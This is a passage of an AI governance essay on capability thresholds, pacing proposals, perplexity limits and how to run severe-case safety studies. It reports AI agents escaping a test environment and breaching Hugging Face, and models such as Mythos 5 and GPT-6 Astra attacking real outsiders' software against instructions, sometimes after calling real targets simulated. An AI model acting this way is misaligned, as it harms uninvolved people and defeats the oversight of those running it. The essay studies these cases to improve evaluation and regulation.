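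The fifth principle would turn the developers' practice of pairing capability thresholds with safeguard standards into law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that authorities could also block a model under the second principle if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. Amodei's outline therefore also includes something close to a risk threshold, which is useful if a dangerous model falls just below the capability threshold.

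*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs on how an earlier draft of the company's bill would work. The Department of Commerce would ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, and an independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. A court would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would have to rule on terms that even evaluators find hard to apply.

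The waiting period in the fourth principle avoids part of the measurement problem, because regulators would have to recognise a large improvement but would not need to know how far above a threshold the model was. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod, the part of a reactor that slows the nuclear reaction. If a new generation took 120 days and the wait added 75 days, a developer would produce about 1.9 generations a year instead of three.

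Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days, which on the same assumptions would still allow 2.7 generations. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended), and says it will wait longer if the improvements fall short by then. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees into safety and security work.

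In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits of risk assessments but doubts that a law could specify the assessments well enough to stop a company from gaming them. That seems right for assessments that a company writes itself, and the embedded evaluators would only partly solve this problem. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would remove the need to decide which safeguards are sufficient, but lawmakers would still have to define "too powerful", and that definition would be a capability threshold.

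A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increased and as human capabilities grew. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

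OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, because developers could track it on one continuous scale. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the logarithm of perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better prediction.

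*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November, gives values for several models. The last column below converts them into the typical probability (geometric mean) of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
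| A recent model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small changes in perplexity have accompanied very large changes in ability, but Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A limit on perplexity would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a known danger.

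The lowest possible log-perplexity is also unknown, though it must be above zero because some text is inherently unpredictable. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.60, but only 17% if it were 0.40. Equal steps in log-perplexity therefore need not represent equal increases in ability, and Pachocki expects smaller steps to mean larger gains as models approach the minimum.

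A more serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can add much more ability afterwards, for example by training the model to reason step by step. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities, although almost three years of progress separate them. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated them as about equally capable. Developers who reached the limit could stop improving pretraining and continue to make their models more dangerous in other ways. OpenAI therefore needs the other evaluations it plans to use, but those bring back the problem of tests with a ceiling.

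Comparing companies would also be difficult because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published values come from internal code, which outsiders cannot use to check them. A shared test text would help if no developer could train on it.

OpenAI has not proposed a value for the first limit. It says the criteria for exceeding it should focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki suggests waiting for a concrete achievement, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This is a better condition than "confidence" because others can check whether it has been met. A limit that can rise whenever its owner feels more confident offers little protection against commercial pressure. Each limit should come with a written list of results that would justify raising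 it and findings that would require lowering it.

The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific, saying that efforts above a certain level of capability or computing power would eventually need an international authority like the IAEA, with power to inspect systems and require audits. Without such an inspector, a developer close to the limit would measure its own perplexity and decide for itself whether its monitoring was good enough to continue.

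## Studying severe cases for AI models above a threshold

Once a model has crossed a threshold, its developer needs to know whether its safeguards would hold in events worse than those its safeguard standard covers. A severe-case study can provide part of the answer. For an AI model, the twelve steps of the container fire studies reduce to six:

1. Choose a real or plausible event that goes beyond the safeguard standard.
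2. Reconstruct it from logs and transcripts.
3. Put the current model and its safeguards in the same situation.
4. Assume that any safeguard of doubtful reliability fails.
5. Estimate the harm.
6. Compare the harm with a limit chosen beforehand.

Developers and outside evaluators already do something like each of these six steps, though seldom all in one study. The last two are much less developed than the others.

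### Existing practice for each step

Two incidents in July 2026 left detailed records. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's account and its plans to prevent a repeat. Two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently.

The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. It had given the models internet access so they could download tools, but OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use it. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project, though that person had nothing to do with the test.

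Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed that attack for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. The fire analysts had to infer temperatures from partly melted aluminium, but AISI had transcripts of the model's actions and its written reasoning. The researchers could restart Mythos 5 from a summary of its work just before the attack, and could change the summary to see whether the model behaved differently. An AI program without internet access simulated the outside world's responses, so these reruns could not harm anyone.

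They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Yet after about four additions, when asked directly, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. An evaluator who relied on those answers would have expected it to stop. Step 3 therefore has to put the model through the event rather than ask it what it would do.

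For step 4, evaluators often switch safeguards off. OpenAI ran its July test without the classifiers that usually filter out dangerous activity, to estimate the most its models could do. The fire analysts similarly assumed that the container's seals had failed, but only in a computer model. Switching off a working AI model's classifiers removes a real protection, and both July incidents happened during tests of this kind. AISI ran its follow-up studies entirely in simulation, which is safer but less realistic.

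The analysts must also state which protections they still count. In the MacArthur Maze study, they stopped counting the seals and relied on the bolts. An AI developer might stop counting its classifiers and rely on isolated computers, monitoring and staff who respond to alarms. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI warned that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. One advance in ability could weaken several protections at once, so multiplying their failure rates as if they were unrelated would make the combination look safer than it is.

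A developer could estimate harm with probabilistic risk assessment, the approach behind the 1975 reactor study. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI. Assessors trace the paths by which a model's abilities could lead to harm in society. They put the likelihood and severity of each path into broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

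Broad bands are suitable when data are scarce, but multiplying them together produces an even wider range. Suppose a model attempts between one and ten attacks a year, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 succeeds, and each success costs between $1 million and $10 million. The expected cost is then between $1,000 and $1 million a year. This range is still useful if its upper end falls below the limit.

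For step 6, a developer can set out the comparison in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The case describes the setting and the safety objective, then gives the argument and evidence that the system meets the objective. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Critics in other industries say that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

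Their example for a current model argues that the model could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. A developer cannot say this about a model that has crossed the relevant threshold. The developer has to argue instead that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm, and a severe-case study can test both claims. In May 2025, AISI published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

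Developers' risk reports, including system cards, contain much of the evidence that a safety case would need, but a safety case must also explain why the test results are sufficient.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has tried step 3 on its own incident. According to Business Today, it replayed the recorded activity with its newer safeguards in place, and they alerted its security team roughly 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the original breach of Hugging Face.

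That would be a large improvement, since OpenAI had not been monitoring the model in July. However, an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, including an alert from a security tool on 27 June. A replay cannot show that staff would respond better to alerts next time.

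A live incident in September provides some evidence about that. Business Today reports that when a model in training reached the internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. This is encouraging, but it is only one event, and OpenAI's staff had good reason to be alert at the time.

The agents in a recording also do the same things whatever the safeguards do, whereas a newer model might take another route or act faster. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after studying this incident, so they should at least catch the same incident again. A harder test would put a current model in a simulation of the same situation and let it choose its own actions. OpenAI would also need to run the safeguards on ordinary work and count the false alarms, since a team that receives too many will respond more slowly to a real alarm.

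KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The fire analysts put their container in the worst plausible position, and a comparable study of AI models would assume that the next victim is less observant.

### AISI's test of Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that AISI designed using the recent incidents. The researchers generated 100 scenarios in which a model faces a difficult hacking challenge, previous attempts have failed and internet access appears to be available. The instructions list the systems the model may attack. The researchers looked for supply-chain attacks against targets outside the challenge. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other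 people use. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model dealt with, and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers.

The main results come from 90 scenarios with five runs each. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5.5, an even older model, never did so, but it was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit while the model was still working on an earlier stage of the attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

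AISI wrote the scenarios to provoke attacks, much as the fire analysts placed their container at the hottest point in the tunnel, so these figures do not estimate how often Astra would attack somebody in normal use. The choice of scenarios also affects the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues give 32% for Astra across 100 scenarios. That is about the rate expected after adding back the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early tests, where Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs.

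The wording of the instructions made an even larger difference. When AISI added a sentence to those same ten scenarios stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra's attack rate fell more than sixfold, to four of 49 runs. The difference between Astra and Sol in the main test was less than fivefold. Clear instructions are therefore a useful safeguard that is easy to add, but they are not enough for a model that still attacks in 8% of such runs.

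Before AISI added the sentence, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs in the ten scenarios. The reply was always an automated instruction to use its best judgement, which Astra treated as permission in 44% of runs. A sensible next experiment would make the automated reply a refusal.

OpenAI's tests suggest the opposite. In its system card, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be right, because most coding tasks presumably have a legitimate solution, whereas AISI's scenarios begin after legitimate approaches have failed. AISI's result is therefore a better guide to a severe case than OpenAI's, which is more informative about everyday work.

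### How good the other safeguards would have to be

Suppose a regulator set a hypothetical limit of one attack per 1,000 runs under the conditions of AISI's test. If the model attempts an attack in a fraction r of runs and the other safeguards stop a fraction s of attempts, then r × (1 − s) must be at most 0.001. The other safeguards would have to stop at least about 99.7% of Astra's attempts (1 − 0.001/0.292) and about 98.4% of Sol's.

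As with the mock attacks on nuclear plants, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes many independent attempts in a row without a miss. The number needed is the smallest n for which sⁿ is at most 5%.

| | At Astra's rate | At Sol's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per 1,000 runs | 292 | 63 |
| Share that the safeguards must stop | 99.66% | 98.41% |
| Attempts needed if they miss none | about 880 | about 190 |
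| Attempts needed if they miss one | about 1,400 | about 300 |
| Runs needed to produce the attempts in the third row | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |

The last row is the same for both models because testing Sol requires fewer attempts, but Sol produces them more rarely. A model that seldom attacks therefore takes no less work to test from scratch. The developer saves effort only if it can reuse recorded attempts, which brings back the problem that recorded agents cannot react.

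A perfect result is also hard to achieve, even with good safeguards. If the safeguards stopped 99.9% of attempts, their failure rate would be less than a third of what Astra's case allows, but they would have only a 41% chance of stopping 880 attempts in a row. A developer with good safeguards should plan a larger test that tolerates a few misses, and should fix the number of attempts beforehand so that it cannot keep testing until the result looks good.

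### Why the attempts are not independent

AISI ran each scenario five times, and five attempts by the same model in the same situation are likely to resemble one another, but the calculation counts each attempt as new information. In the extreme case where all five always had the same outcome, the 880 attempts would provide only as much information as 176 independent ones. A perfect result would then show only that the safeguards stop at least 98.3% of attempts, which would allow about five attacks per 1,000 runs instead of one.

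The same problem affects the 29.2%. Its 95% range would be about 25% to 33% if all 450 runs were independent, but about 20% to 39% if the five runs of each scenario always agreed.

Using many different scenarios helps, but all the attempts still come from one model. If that model tends to overlook a method, hundreds of attempts may never include it, even if another model or a human attacker would try it first. An AISI case study published in November 2026 also found that the way evaluators choose attacks can make tests of monitoring misleading.

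### Why simulated rates may not transfer

A model that recognises a simulation may attack more readily because it expects no real harm. Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, so its attack rate in real situations could be well below 29%. Souly and colleagues still consider the behaviour worrying. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its reasons for suspecting a simulation were false. It once dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it had counted 63 characters. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and attacked them anyway, which is a further reason for caution.

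Recognising a test of alignment can have the opposite effect. Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5 on the 100 scenarios.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
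| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | Astra | 32% |

The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

Even the two zeros in the table may have different causes. When Opus 5.5 held back, its written reasoning was mostly about the scope of the task or the possible harm. GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles, as was Mythos 5's in the runs where it did not attack. A more capable model or an easier target could remove those obstacles. A developer should therefore record why a model held back as well as whether it did, although written reasoning may not reveal the real cause.

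Simulated computers can also be easier or harder to attack than real ones. AISI's Zero Energy is an imitation company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of it in every completed run. But Zero Energy had no security staff to respond, some of its protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, the models might have been more effective with a larger budget or a human guide. Nobody has measured the effects of most of these differences.

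### Where the comparison with engineering is weakest

Many people have compared AI with nuclear technology, and many others have objected. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field, many of them about weapons and international agreements. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be informative even where the fields differ, because learning that a successful nuclear policy probably would not work for AI is useful. The container studies are useful for the same reason, since the steps that transfer badly to AI are the ones that need new methods.

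The most serious gap is the lack of an agreed acceptance limit. Buhl and colleagues offer one only as an illustration: a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 difficult hacking tests a year and just meets the invented target of one attack per 1,000 tests. The tests would cause ten attacks a year, so to stay below the limit, each attack would need a less than one in 100 million chance of killing at least 1,000 people, which no experiment could show.

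A regulator could instead limit something that evaluators can count, such as attacks that reach outside systems. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as the 800°C test temperature was, but at least all developers would have to meet the same one. It should apply per year as well as per run, because doubling the number of runs doubles the expected number of attacks.

AI also has few recorded severe events. Probabilistic risk assessment partly addresses this because it was designed to combine limited records with models and expert judgement. But Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that engineers usually build these estimates from the failure rates of separate parts, and nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like pumps and valves. Giving the estimates as broad bands shows the resulting uncertainty but does not reduce it.

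The better reply is that AI incidents are unusually easy to repeat. Nobody can restart the Baltimore fire in its second hour with one detail changed, but AISI did the equivalent many times with Mythos 5. Evaluators can learn a great deal about a known kind of failure by repeating it, but repetition helps much less with unknown kinds. AISI calls spotting those "an urgent and open technical question", and evaluators could look for them with an AI version of the banks' reverse stress tests.

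Results for AI models also go out of date quickly, whereas the MacArthur Maze study will remain valid for the GA-4 as long as nobody changes the container. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and Sol in none. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

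Repeating a study costs much less than designing one. At the median cost of $168 a run, the 12 attempts would have cost about $2,000, so it is reasonable for a developer to repeat its severe-case studies for every important new version of a model. The developer will need new cases once the old ones become too easy or a model has learned to recognise them.

Developers largely assess themselves. After the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that outside critics, including the founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models involved already met OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this. To settle such a dispute, critics would need access to the model and its records as well as the published threshold.

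Outside evaluators with good access are the best remedy available. AISI could examine Astra's full written reasoning, and it published a less favorable result than OpenAI's own. Unless the law requires access, this depends on the developer's cooperation. Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. For example, AISI was investigating an incident in its own tests when it studied Mythos 5, and it has given METR the transcripts for an independent review of the incident. A developer's safety case should also be reviewed independently.

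### A template for one threshold

A developer could put the essential decisions for each threshold on one page and publish most of it. A threshold usually needs more than one severe case. For example, OpenAI separates malicious users of Astra from unauthorised actions by the model itself. Theft of the model's weights is a third case.

The page should say when the study expires. In the example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must write a new safety case once a model has received extra training that used more than 10% as much computing as its original pretraining, or has gained more than a year's expected improvement from better tools and prompts. Both triggers are better than a fixed date alone, because a model can change a great deal between annual reviews.

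It should also specify what happens while a decision is pending. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a suitable measure, in which OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards. After the study, whoever is responsible can choose from the same responses as other regulators, which range from a new operating rule to a published decision to change nothing.

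The template below covers a threshold for models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Its numbers and deadlines are invented, and each developer would list the exact model versions covered.

| | Model attacks outsiders by itself | People misuse the model | Thieves take the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe case** | The July 2026 incidents, with a newer model and a less observant victim | Many attackers share a method that defeats the model's refusals | A state programme targets the developer with help from an insider |
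| **Assume these fail** | Classifiers | Refusals and classifiers | Outer network defences |
| **Still count, with evidence** | Isolation, monitoring, staff response | Customer checks, account monitoring, staff response | Limits on staff access, detection of large transfers |
| **Limit** | One attack per 1,000 severe-case runs, and a yearly total | One serious incident in ten years | No complete copy leaves the developer's control |
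| **Who runs the study** | Outside evaluator with access to full transcripts | Outside evaluator, using attackers the developer did not choose | Government security agency |
| **Who decides** | Named executive within 30 days, with written reasons to the regulator | Same | Same, after consulting the agency |
| **Protection until then** | No large training runs or hacking tests with internet access | Vetted customers only | Weights only on isolated computers |
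| **Review when** | A new version appears, its tools or instructions change, or any model attacks a real outsider | A new version appears, access widens, or a method of misuse spreads | Staff access changes, an intruder gets in, or attackers gain a new capability |
| **Latest review date** | Six months after the last study | Six months | Six months |
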